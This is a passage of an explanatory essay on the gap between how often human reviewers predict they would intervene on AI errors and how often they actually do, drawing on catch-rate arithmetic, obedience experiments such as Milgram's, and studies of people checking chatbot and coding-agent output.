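# How often reviewers say they would stop a misbehaving AI system, and how often they do

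## What the gap is and how it can be measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what an AI system produces or does, and step in when it goes wrong. Lawyers check the citations in filings that AI helped to draft. Programmers approve or refuse the commands proposed by a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, in order to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). How much protection oversight gives depends on how often people stop an error when there is one. Asking them what they would do, or what they usually do, is much easier than measuring this, but their answers can differ greatly from their behaviour.

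In an emergency motion filed in a bankruptcy case on April 9, 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell included citations that an AI tool had made up. The firm had rules to prevent this, which Andrew Dietderich, the partner who apologised to the judge, described in a letter reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026). Before lawyers can use generative AI, they must complete two training modules, which teach them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual also requires an independent check of every citation that comes from an AI program. The lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the firm's general citation review also missed the made-up citations. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created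 by AI* reports that the firm's corrections listed around three dozen errors, including some clerical errors that the firm did not attribute to AI.

If asked in March whether they would let an invented case go to a judge, any lawyer at the firm would surely have said no and meant it. That answer would not have helped anyone predict the April motion. The motion alone doesn't establish how often the firm's lawyers miss invented citations either, because nobody outside the firm knows how many they caught in other filings. It shows only that the failure can happen.

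### The terms

A *reviewer* is a person whose job includes checking an AI system's output or actions and who can change or stop them. An *intervention* is any act that keeps an AI error from taking effect, whether the reviewer flags the output, corrects it, rejects it or stops the system. The *catch rate* is then a simple fraction:

catch rate = AI errors on which the reviewer intervened ÷ all AI errors that came before the reviewer

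The denominator is the awkward part, because the errors that get through are mostly the ones nobody counts.

A reviewer can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting everything, so the catch rate needs to be reported with the rate of *needless overrides*, which are interventions against correct AI outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that scores an observer on hits and false alarms together. In research on AI advice, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The catch rate is 100% minus the over-reliance rate, and under-reliance is the same as needless override.

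The two trade off in practice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had people decide whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI system that was right in 92.5% of cases. In one of three experiments, participants decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They followed the AI less often than when its answer appeared alongside the faces, so they avoided some of its mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the experiments, so measuring only over-reliance would have made the change look like a success.

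The *intervention gap* is the difference, in percentage points, between how often people say they intervene or would intervene when an AI system errs and how often they do. What they say is measured as either *anticipated intervention*, which is how often they say in advance that they would intervene if the AI erred, or *self-reported intervention*, which is how often they say afterwards, or in general, that they check and intervene. If reviewers expect to stop 90% of errors but stop 24%, the gap is 66 points.

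### Forecasts, habits and behaviour

Anticipated and self-reported intervention are easy to confuse because both are measured with questionnaires, but they can be inaccurate for different reasons. Reviewers predicting what they would do have to imagine the situation, while those reporting their habits rely on memory, which doesn't include the errors they never noticed. Someone who caught four errors last year and missed twelve can honestly say that they correct the AI's mistakes whenever they see them.

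Ratings of trust are an even less direct measure of the catch rate, but researchers often collect them because they are easy to gather. *Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 paper on how people respond to an AI's written reasoning, adopts an older account in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions and intentions to behaviour, with a mismatch possible at each step. It therefore asks participants to flag errors as well as rate their trust. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of an AI tool for literature reviews, asked participants how far they trusted the tool's summaries without additional human checking. The median answer was 3 out of 5, and the paper does not treat these ratings as evidence that anyone would skip the check.

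Self-reports are somewhat informative about behavior. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people's ratings of their advisors mostly tracked how much they relied on them, but there were exceptions. In one experiment, participants' estimates of how often human advisors erred rose and fell with the advisors' actual error rates, while their reliance on those advisors did not, and they kept taking the advice.

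### Four stages between an error and an intervention

"Intervening" sounds like one act. For a reviewer who catches an error on purpose it is the last of four, and the catch rate is the product of the chances of getting through each:

P(intervene given error) = P(look) × P(find, given look) × P(judge it serious, given find) × P(act, given judgement)

A reviewer must look at the faulty output, find that something in it is wrong, judge the fault serious enough to matter, and act on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities of these four steps are 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, each given that the previous one happened. Out of 100 errors, the reviewer looks at 60, finds 30, judges 27 serious and acts on about 24. About three in four errors get past the reviewer, even though the reviewer completes each step at least half the time.

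Anyone who answers the usual survey question, "Would you override the AI if it made an error?", starts from a known error, so the first two stages are already complete. If the question also describes the error as plainly serious, the person only has to predict whether they would act, and in the example the accurate answer is 90%. If the question leaves the seriousness open, the accurate answer is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The same reviewer can therefore give an accurate 90% forecast and have a 24% catch rate. Some of a large intervention gap, possibly most of it, may arise because the question covers one stage and the measurement covers four, so the gap alone is not evidence that people misjudge their own courage or diligence.

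The breakdown also helps in choosing a remedy. Urging the reviewer in the example to be braver, so that they act on every error they spot, raises the catch rate from 24% to 27%. Getting them to look at everything would alone raise it to about 41%, and making errors easier to find, so that they spot 90% of those they look at, would alone raise it to about 44%.

The formula leaves out cases where a reviewer rejects a faulty output without having found the fault, for example because they distrust the system in general. Its four numbers also apply only to a particular set of errors and reviewers. A misspelt name and an invented court case have different chances of being noticed, so a value of 0.5 from one task can't be assumed to hold for another.

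Review of the Sullivan & Cromwell motion seems to have failed at the first two stages. The lawyers did not check the AI's output as the policy required, and the second check, a citation review, missed the invented material. Nothing in Dietderich's letter suggests that anyone noticed that a case did not exist and let it stand.

Few researchers measure the stages separately. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of people using AI systems that sometimes make things up. They sorted the studies by a similar scheme, which distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, successfully or not) and reliance (letting the answer affect the decision). All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So when a warning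 label fails to change people's decisions, it is usually impossible to tell whether they ignored the label, checked and found nothing, or found the error and went along with it. People do sometimes check and miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

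### What stops a reviewer at each stage

*Keeping an Eye on AI* is the fullest recent attempt to list what oversight needs to work. It came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. For monitoring to work, the relevant information must be available to the reviewer, who must detect it and interpret it correctly. These three preconditions fit the first three stages fairly well, with the useful addition that looking harder will not help if the signs of an error never reach the reviewer's screen.

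For its last stage, the framework builds on an earlier paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), and covers two questions. The first is whether the reviewer is able to act. This requires authority (the permission and access to stop the system), the skill to intervene, a correct understanding of the situation, and willingness, which depends on the reviewer's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility. Where several people share the job, they must also coordinate. The second is whether the intervention is feasible in the circumstances, which depends on how often the reviewer must intervene, how much effort each intervention takes, the consequences of a delay, and the harm a mistaken intervention could do.

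Coordination between overseers is easy to underrate. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. Something similar happened in Fargo, North Dakota, where police received a facial-recognition lead from a neighbouring department. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that, according to the Fargo police chief, detectives wrongly assumed the other department had also submitted the surveillance photographs. The woman the software had picked out spent more than five months in jail before the detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges.

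The framework is a checklist of what can go wrong at each stage. Its four worked examples, from air traffic control to insulin delivery, were done on paper and include no catch rates, so the framework doesn't measure how often these failures happen.

Two well-known tendencies weaken the early stages in particular. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. It makes a reviewer less likely to look at all, and it can also distort the search, since a person who has already seen the AI's answer may weigh everything else against it. Kokje and colleagues call this anchoring and withheld the AI's answer to avoid it.

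*Alert fatigue* is declining attention to warnings or prompts that are frequent and mostly unimportant. It can happen even if the reviewer doesn't think highly of the AI. A person who must approve every action of a system that is nearly always harmless learns, correctly, that the next prompt is probably harmless too, and reads it less closely. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI output quickly, both of which contribute to the problem. Trying to reduce automation bias with extra warnings can make alert fatigue worse, because each warning is one more prompt for a tired reviewer to click through.

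People answering a survey can't easily notice either tendency in themselves. They see the hypothetical error on its own, already labelled as an error, whereas at work they would have to spot it among an afternoon's approvals.

### Why an approval rate is not a catch rate

Companies that run AI systems can often measure their reviewers' *approval rate*, the share of requests or outputs that reviewers let through. On its own, this rate is very weak evidence of how many errors reviewers catch. Observed rates appear later, with the records of deployed systems.

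Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 requests for permission, 20 of them dangerous, and the reviewer approves 97% of all requests. The 30 refusals could include anywhere from none to all 20 of the dangerous requests.

| Dangerous requests among the 30 refusals | Catch rate | Needless overrides | Share of the 980 safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 20 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 10 | 1.0% |

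A reviewer who catches every dangerous request and one who refuses requests at random could both have the same 97% approval rate. If the random reviewer refused 30 requests, they would catch, on average, 0.6 of the 20 dangerous ones, a catch rate of 3%.

The approval rate puts an upper limit on the catch rate when there are fewer refusals than dangerous requests. A reviewer who approved 99.5% of 1,000 requests would refuse only five, so if 20 of the requests were dangerous, the catch rate could not exceed 25%. But calculating that limit also requires the number of dangerous requests, which can't be worked out from the approval rate.

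Raees and Papangelis make the same argument about agreement with AI advice. A person who agrees with a highly accurate system will usually be right, but this doesn't show whether they could have told a wrong answer from a right one. In the face-matching task, a participant who agreed with the AI every time would have scored 92.5% with a catch rate of zero. Raees and Papangelis excluded several studies from their review because the researchers had recorded only measures such as accuracy or agreement.

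### What each kind of study can show

The most direct way to measure an intervention gap is to ask reviewers how often they would intervene, then show the same people errors and count how often they do. This is the only design that shows how wrong a given individual was about themselves, but asking the question can change the behaviour. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests and found that people who had answered a question about what they would do were slightly more likely to do it afterwards. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, and it was larger for behaviours that are easy and socially desirable. If an effect of that size carried over to AI review, a standard conversion would turn a catch rate of 24% into one of about 33%. Checking an AI's work is socially desirable,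 so asking for a forecast beforehand probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. How much smaller is uncertain. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title, note that their own review and the one by Wood and colleagues reached different conclusions, and they consider the case for using such questions in public health limited. Asking after the task would not help much, because by then the person is no longer forecasting. A better safeguard is to add a separate group that faces the errors without making a forecast.

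Researchers can avoid the problem by having one group predict what they would do and another group act. If they assign people to the groups at random, the difference between the average prediction and the average behaviour is a fair estimate of the gap for that population. It doesn't measure how accurate any one person's prediction is. If half the population would always intervene, the other half never would, and everyone predicted the opposite of what they would do, the average prediction and the average behaviour would both be 50%. The measured gap would be zero even though every prediction was wrong.

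Either design needs a count of errors, and the cleanest way to get one is to use *planted errors*, which researchers insert themselves. Because the researchers know how many errors there are, they can compute the catch rate. If they include enough correct outputs, they can also compute how often reviewers override the system needlessly. But it is hard to make planted errors typical, since the researchers decide how obvious and how frequent they are. Participants also generally know that they are in a study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which looks at developers working with software agents, criticizes much of the empirical research for consisting of controlled studies of "mostly artificial verification tasks" with proxy measures.

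Small choices in the analysis also affect the measured catch rate. Kokje and colleagues included a few trials in which the AI declared a man's face and a woman's face to be the same person, and they dropped participants who failed two or more of these attention checks. That is ordinary practice and sensible for their purpose, but those trials were themselves planted errors, and the people who failed them were the reviewers most likely to accept an error. An experiment that excludes them will tend to overestimate the catch rate of the workforce at large.

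Logs of deployed systems have the opposite strengths. The stakes are real and nobody is performing for an experimenter, but the logs leave a lot out. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a 2026 study of real conversations with chatbots, notes that such records show what users say next but mostly don't capture their private beliefs or later decisions. A user who doubts an answer, closes the window and calls a colleague looks the same in the log as one who believes it.

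The logs also lack the denominator, the total number of dangerous requests, and estimating it afterwards takes a lot of expert time when errors are rare. In the example of 1,000 requests, an auditor could draw 100 of the 970 approved ones at random and have experts examine them. The sample would contain about two dangerous requests on average if the reviewer had caught none, and about one if the reviewer had caught half. An auditor who found a single dangerous request could hardly tell whether the reviewer had caught half the dangerous requests or none.

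## Experiments on predicted and actual resistance to human wrongdoing

Since the early 1960s, social psychologists have asked some people how they would respond to another person's wrongdoing and observed how others actually responded. In these experiments, a scientist orders painful electric shocks, a researcher wants students to deceive other students, or a young man makes a racist remark. Far fewer people resisted than predicted. However, the wrongdoing is easy to see, which limits what the experiments can show about AI errors.

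### Predictions of obedience in Milgram's experiment

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited volunteers for what he called a study of punishment and learning. Each volunteer played a "teacher" who was told to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks increased with each of 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." In the version that Milgram (1963) described, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to the last switch, many of them sweating, trembling and stuttering.

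Milgram also asked people unfamiliar with the results to predict them. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) reports that Yale seniors expected 1.2% of volunteers to reach the last switch, and 40 psychiatrists expected 0.125%. Milgram wrote in *The Perils of Obedience* that the psychiatrists thought most volunteers would stop by 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be freed.

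These forecasts were about other people, so they don't show how well anyone predicts their own conduct. They also depend heavily on how the experiment is described. Blass cites a 1971 study in which Don Mixon read people the method section of Milgram's paper and asked how 100 American men would behave. Women expected about 34 of them to obey fully and men expected about 44, which is still too low but much closer to the actual result. When Mixon then changed the description to make it clear that the learner was in danger, none of the forecasters predicted complete obedience, but 90% did when he played down the signs of harm.

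### Refusing an unethical request

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) set up a less dramatic situation that included a way to report the wrongdoer. An experimenter told Dutch university students about research on sensory deprivation that had caused panic and hallucinations. He then asked them to write an enthusiastic message persuading other students to take part, without mentioning the risks. Participants could write it, refuse, or report him by putting a form for the ethics committee into a mailbox in the room. Of 149 students, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported him. In a separate sample of 138 people asked to predict their own behaviour, only 4% thought they would write the message.

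The two samples might have differed in other ways. A follow-up at the University of Palermo, *On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017), addressed this by randomly assigning 600 students to six conditions of 100 each. The experimenter said that he had stopped some earlier participants from leaving when they asked to, and that his career mattered more to him than a person's safety. He left each student alone for two minutes to think, then came back and asked for the message. Only 21% refused. Among students who instead read a detailed description of the same procedure, 86% predicted that they would refuse. The difference is 65 points, plus or minus about 10 points of sampling error.

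This is the cleanest of these comparisons, though the two conditions differed. The forecasters read a description of the situation outside the laboratory and never met the experimenter. *On the dynamics of disobedience* acknowledges that asking "What would you do?" may have hinted that something was wrong and called for unusual action, and that students in the room may have seen the experimenter as a kind person who needed their help.

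### Hearing a racist remark

Kerry Kawakami and colleagues studied a smaller act of resistance in an experiment published in *Science* in 2009. Students waited in a room with two actors, one black and one white. The black actor accidentally knocked the white actor's knee and then briefly left the room. According to *The Psychologist*, the white actor then said nothing, made a mildly racist comment or used a racist slur. When the black actor came back, the students had to choose one of the actors as a partner for the next task.

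After a racist comment, 63% of the students in the room chose the white actor, according to York University's *Study finds reactions to racism not as strong as we think*. Among other students who only imagined the scene, 25% of those who read about it and 17% of those who watched a video said they would choose him, Yale Daily News reported. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists* instead gives 71% for the students in the room, and puts the total number of participants at 196.

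Students were, if anything, more likely to choose the white actor after he used a slur than in a condition where he said nothing, according to National Geographic's *People overestimate their reactions to racism*. Some of the students who chose him might have preferred him anyway, but the slur did not reduce how often he was chosen. Choosing a partner is very different from confronting someone, though, and the result doesn't show how many students would have objected aloud if asked for their opinion.

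Converting every result into the share of people who resisted makes the experiments easier to compare:

| What counted as resistance | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping before Milgram's last switch | Yale seniors, about others | 98.8% | 35% | 64 points |
| Stopping before Milgram's last switch | Mixon's forecasters, about others | 56–66% | 35% | 21–31 points |
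| Not writing the message, Netherlands | Separate sample, about themselves | 96% | 23% | 73 points |
| Not writing the message, Palermo | Randomly assigned group, about themselves | 86% | 21% | 65 points |
| Choosing the black partner | Readers, about themselves | 75% | 37% | 38 points |
| Choosing the black partner | Video watchers, about themselves | 83% | 37% | 46 points |

In each of these experiments, people predicted more resistance than actually occurred, but the size of the gap varied. Describing Milgram's experiment differently cut the gap by more than half, so 65 points is not a general measure of human overconfidence.

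### Telling people the true rate

Philip Mazzocco and colleagues tested whether telling people how others behaved makes them less optimistic about themselves. The study's abstract appears in Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care's *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication* (2025). The 414 online participants read an account of taking part in Milgram's experiment, then marked the switch at which they would stop and the switch at which the average person would. Before answering, half learned that 65% of the real participants had gone to the end.

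ScienceBlog's *Most People Think They'd Resist Authority* reports that participants predicted, on average, that they would stop at about switch 7 of 30 and that the average person would stop at about switch 12. Those who learned the true figure changed their predictions for others but hardly changed them for themselves. Having heard of Milgram's work before also made no real difference to self-predictions. PsyPost's *New study on the Milgram experiment indicates agentic narcissists are aware of* (2022) describes a different study, in which people who knew the experiment were even more inclined to think they would quit before their peers.

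The materials may have made the self-predictions somewhat too optimistic. The scenario, printed in *Basic Instructions for Participants*, describes readers growing uncomfortable and repeatedly saying they want to stop. Readers then predict at what level, "if any", they would disobey. The text therefore already includes much of the resistance they are supposed to predict. But this can't explain why the 65% figure changed one prediction and not the other, since both groups read the same scenario.

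Mazzocco's study measured only forecasts. People might behave better even if they don't update their self-image, but the little evidence on behaviour is discouraging. Blass describes an unpublished 1982 experiment in which Shelton had 24 people read a detailed synopsis of Milgram's study and answer questions about it. She then put them in charge of a similar session, with an actor as the teacher. The actor grew anxious, complained of stomach pains and pleaded to stop, but 22 of the 24 kept ordering the shocks up to 450 volts. Despite having just read about obedience to an experimenter, they apparently did not recognise that they were obeying Shelton in the same way. The experiment was small and, as Blass describes it, had no comparison group that hadn't read the synopsis, so reading it may still have helped somewhat.

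Blass also checked whether obedience fell as Milgram's findings became widely known. He found practically no correlation between the year of publication and the obedience rate across Milgram's standard conditions and their replications, published between 1963 and 1985.

Training that tells reviewers "people miss most AI errors" may therefore lower their opinion of their colleagues but not of themselves. Hearing about good behaviour also seems to have little effect. In Palermo, 26% of students refused to write the message after the experimenter told them that the previous student had refused, which was not significantly more than the 21% who refused without being told. When two actors objected in the room, 76% refused. Students who only heard about a refusal also knew that refusing was possible, but they had nobody in the room objecting with them.

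### How far intentions lead to action

Forecasts are related to intentions, which psychologists have studied much more. To find out whether intentions cause behaviour, Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. Strengthening intentions also changed behaviour, but considerably less. Intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move the average person above about 75% of the untreated group, while behaviour rose by 0.36, enough to move them above about 64%. In a review of the field, *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) estimated that people carry out their intentions about half the time.

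If we treat the forecasts in Palermo as intentions, the students there fell well short of half, since 86% expected to refuse and 21% did. This is perhaps because people usually form intentions about things they have done before and will have several chances to do, such as exercising, while few people have practice at defying a researcher.

What a reviewer intends also matters. A reviewer who intends to stop the AI if it makes a serious mistake has to notice the mistake first. Intending to look up every citation can lead the reviewer to errors they would otherwise have missed, because they check even when nothing seems wrong. If-then plans, which attach an action to a specific cue, can strengthen this kind of intention.

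### Why the forecasts are wrong

One explanation is that people imagine the request and their own values but leave out the pressure of the situation, such as the awkwardness of saying no to someone standing in front of them. Mazzocco compares the gap between imagining the situation and being in it to the difference between watching a horror film and being chased by a murderer. The situation certainly has large effects. Full obedience ranged from 0% to 93% across Milgram's variations, according to a Macmillan textbook. In Palermo, 59% refused when the experimenter added that anyone who wrote the message would also have to attend a series of long meetings. One of these students thought the research valuable and refused only to avoid the meetings, a motive that people predicting their own moral courage would be unlikely to consider.

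But people don't always underrate the influence of the situation. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research in which people predicted what leads employees to report wrongdoing. They expected organisational factors to matter much more than those factors seemed to, and misjudged the importance of loyalty and concern for others. A safer conclusion is that people are poor at judging which influences matter in a given setting.

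Another cause is that people mispredict their emotions. They expect to be so angry that they will have to act, but then they don't get angry. Kawakami's students predicted that the racist remark would upset them badly, but those who heard it were no more upset than those who heard nothing. Elizabeth Dunn, a co-author, suggests that people may protect themselves from distress by reinterpreting the slur as a joke or a harmless comment. People can also underestimate their emotional reactions. *The Emotional Impact of Ambivalent Sexism* (Bosson, Pinel and Vandello, 2009) compared the forecasts of 188 students with women's reports of their actual experiences. The students overestimated the impact of hostile sexism and underestimated that of benevolent sexism, which is patronising but looks kind. Reviewers who rely on feeling alarmed to prompt them may therefore fail to act when an error looks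 ordinary.

The third proposed cause is people's belief that they are better than average, and Mazzocco's numbers give a rough estimate of how much it explains. Since 65% of Milgram's volunteers reached switch 30, the true average was at least 19.5, even if the rest had refused to press any. Participants predicted that they themselves would stop at about switch 7, which is at least 12.5 switches too low. They predicted that the average person would stop at about 12, so believing they were better than others accounts for five of those switches. The remaining 7.5 or more come from misjudging people in general.

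### Objections to the evidence

Milgram's experiments have been heavily criticised, partly on ethical grounds. According to the Macmillan textbook, scholars who worked through his archives found that he debriefed participants less thoroughly, and that they were more distressed, than he had suggested. Other criticisms bear directly on the comparison with forecasts. Mixon argued that the volunteers had good reason to believe nobody would come to harm, because they were in a scientific laboratory and trusted the experimenter's assurance that the shocks were painful but not dangerous. Forecasters were imagining a different situation, since they read about "potentially dangerous" shocks and never had to decide whether to trust an expert's judgement about safety.

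Mixon's own forecasts show that his point explains part of the difference, but it doesn't make the behaviour harmless. Blass quotes a reply by Hamilton, who compares the volunteers to employees who follow instructions to make an unsafe product because they can't believe their company would endanger customers for profit.

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, question whether people who do harm in such settings are blindly conforming. They argue that these people may instead identify with an authority who presents the harm as virtuous. *Shock treatment*, a digital restaging of Milgram's research, fits this account. Participants who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks, yet nearly all refused to go on after the prompt that most resembled an order, "you have no other choice". If this account is right, the volunteers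 were cooperating with a project they thought worthwhile, and asking people whether they would "obey" is a poor way to predict whether they would help.

The forecasts in these studies have their own weakness. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, compare methods for studying people who report wrongdoing in their organisation. In scenario studies, which describe a wrong and ask participants what they would do, participants can easily tell what the researcher is measuring and lose nothing by giving the admirable answer. Over 60% of people in the scenario studies they looked at said they would report, while fewer than 40% did so in laboratory experiments and economic games, where reporting was a real act or cost money. The comparison is only suggestive, because Fischer and Gollwitzer picked just two studies for each method, mostly for convenience, and the wrongs differed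 from one study to the next.

Their criticism doesn't establish whether forecasters believed their own forecasts or were trying to look good. The figure is too high in either case, so the distinction hardly matters to anyone using a survey to plan oversight. It matters more for fixing the survey, because anonymity or a penalty for wrong forecasts might reduce showing off but would do little to correct sincere mistakes.

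Studies that ask people what they did in the past don't rely on imagined situations, but they typically ask only about wrongdoing that people saw, so they have the same flaw as reviewers' reports of their own habits.

### What carries over to AI errors

Participants in these experiments learned of the problem without having to look for it. The Palermo experimenter explained the dangers himself, and Kawakami's students heard the remark. This left two of the stages between an error and an intervention, judging the problem serious and acting on it, and the results don't cleanly separate them. For example, *On the dynamics of disobedience* could not rule out that some of the students who wrote the message thought the request reasonable.

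With many AI errors, the reviewer fails earlier, by not noticing the error. A reviewer who passes an invented court case usually doesn't know it is invented, so they face no conflict between conscience and pressure. The obedience studies don't measure how often this happens.

The pressure to comply is also likely to be weaker when the reviewer is dealing with software. Rejecting a paragraph or a command usually offends nobody, so reviewers who notice a serious error probably act on it far more often than the students in Palermo, 21% of whom refused. The human experiments are more relevant when another person wants the AI's output accepted, such as a manager who wants the product released on Friday or a senior colleague who has already approved the output. Rejecting the output then means disappointing someone, and reviewers' confident predictions that they would resist deserve little trust.

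Reviewers might defer to an AI system for some of the same reasons that Milgram's volunteers deferred to the experimenter. When Blass showed students a film of an obedient volunteer and asked them to rank six explanations for his obedience, they ranked the experimenter's scientific expertise first and his right to give orders a close second, though the difference was not significant. An AI system has no right to give orders, but users may well credit it with expertise. Its fluent assurance that a command is safe to run could persuade a reviewer that an apparent problem isn't one, much as the experimenter's assurance about the shocks could persuade a volunteer.

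## Experiments that compare people's expectations with their behaviour towards AI

No published study seems to have asked reviewers how often they would override an AI system's errors and then measured how often they did. Some of the closest experiments compare people's predictions with their behaviour but include no AI errors, while others include AI errors but don't ask for predictions. Together, they still show a good deal about which parts of their own behaviour people misjudge.

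### Predicting one's own use of AI

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared how often people say they would use a chatbot for simple tasks with how often they use one. They wrote 24 tasks, all short enough to finish unaided in under five minutes. Half were easy, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming one Olympic medalist, and half were slightly harder, such as naming five medalists. A sample of 498 American adults did four tasks each, with an optional chatbot below the answer box. Other participants only read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do each one alone or with help from an AI model.

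The people who read the tasks chose AI for 33% of them, while those who did the tasks used it for 47%. The difference was larger on the easy versions (20% versus 38%) than on the harder ones (46% versus 57%). For five of the tasks, an average of 2.3% of readers wanted AI, but between 21% and 54% of the people doing them used it.

Yu and colleagues measured expectations and behaviour in separate groups because people who have just said they would work alone may then do so to be consistent. As in Palermo, the result is only an average gap. Some people took part in both samples, so the groups were not fully separate.

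The 14-point gap probably overstates how badly people predict their own use. The question was about preference, and someone can prefer to add two numbers unaided while suspecting that they would end up using a chatbot on the same page. The researchers also counted a single prompt as use, so a participant who worked out the sum and then asked the chatbot to confirm it counted as a user, even though they could fairly be said to have solved it "independently".

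More importantly, the experiment measured how much people relied on AI, not how often they intervened. Nobody counted how many wrong answers the chatbot gave or how many of them participants accepted, and a person who uses AI for half their work may check all of its output. But underestimating use still matters for oversight, because people who do so also underestimate how much there is to check. Someone who expects to use AI for 33 tasks in 100 but uses it for 47 will let through about 42% more AI errors than they expected, even if they were right about the AI's error rate and the share of errors they catch.

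A second study by the same team suggests why people use AI more than they expect to. Participants predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, and on the easy tasks it made them about 10 seconds slower. They predicted their unaided times quite well (99 seconds against an actual 93.7), so they mainly misjudged how long the tasks would take with AI. Practice with AI didn't correct this in a third study. People who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next two, compared with 27.7% for people who had started unaided, and they were less likely to agree that working alone was faster. The study covered only a single session, so it is weak evidence about people who have used AI for months.

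### Checking the code and missing the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* includes AI errors, which Yu and colleagues left out, but collects no forecast of what participants would do. Its 36 participants, who all knew some Python, used a coding agent to write six short functions for jobs such as billing members and scheduling classes. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic tests that participants had to run before finishing. In the remaining two it had a visible defect, which made the tests fail and came with a comment that pointed out the problem. The researchers told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality, so passing them did not mean the code was correct.

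In the billing task, for example, the silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A reviewer could find this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome, a catch rate of 39%. The researchers also went through each participant's messages, test runs and edits to see how far each attempt got:

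| Stage reached | All tasks (71) | Round 1 (36) | Round 2 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 (92%) | 33 (92%) | 32 (91%) |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 (56%) | 18 (50%) | 22 (63%) |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 (49%) | 15 (42%) | 20 (57%) |
| Recognised the defect | 30 (42%) | 11 (31%) | 19 (54%) |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 (37%) | 9 (25%) | 17 (49%) |
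| Fixed it by any route | 28 (39%) | 10 (28%) | 18 (51%) |

Nearly all participants looked at the agent's work. The most common failure was stopping at generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work, which happened in 23 attempts. In five other cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 30 cases where they recognised it.

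Participants fixed 87% of the defects they noticed, so 87% would have been the accurate answer if someone had asked how often they would fix a defect they noticed. That is almost 50 points above their catch rate. Fixing the four defects they noticed but left in place would have raised the catch rate only to 45%.

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 missed defects with valid ratings. A rating of 4 leaves some room for doubt, but participants were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. Average confidence ranged only from 3.83 to 4.50 across tasks, while the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75%.

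Participants gave these ratings after checking one finished piece of code and seeing it pass, so the ratings are not forecasts. They are closer to self-reported intervention, and both tend to be too high because people don't know about the errors they missed.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones, so a manager couldn't use the ratings to pick out the careful reviewers. Finding a defect may also make people feel they were thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 where they missed it), but some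 of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

#### Learning from one's own misses

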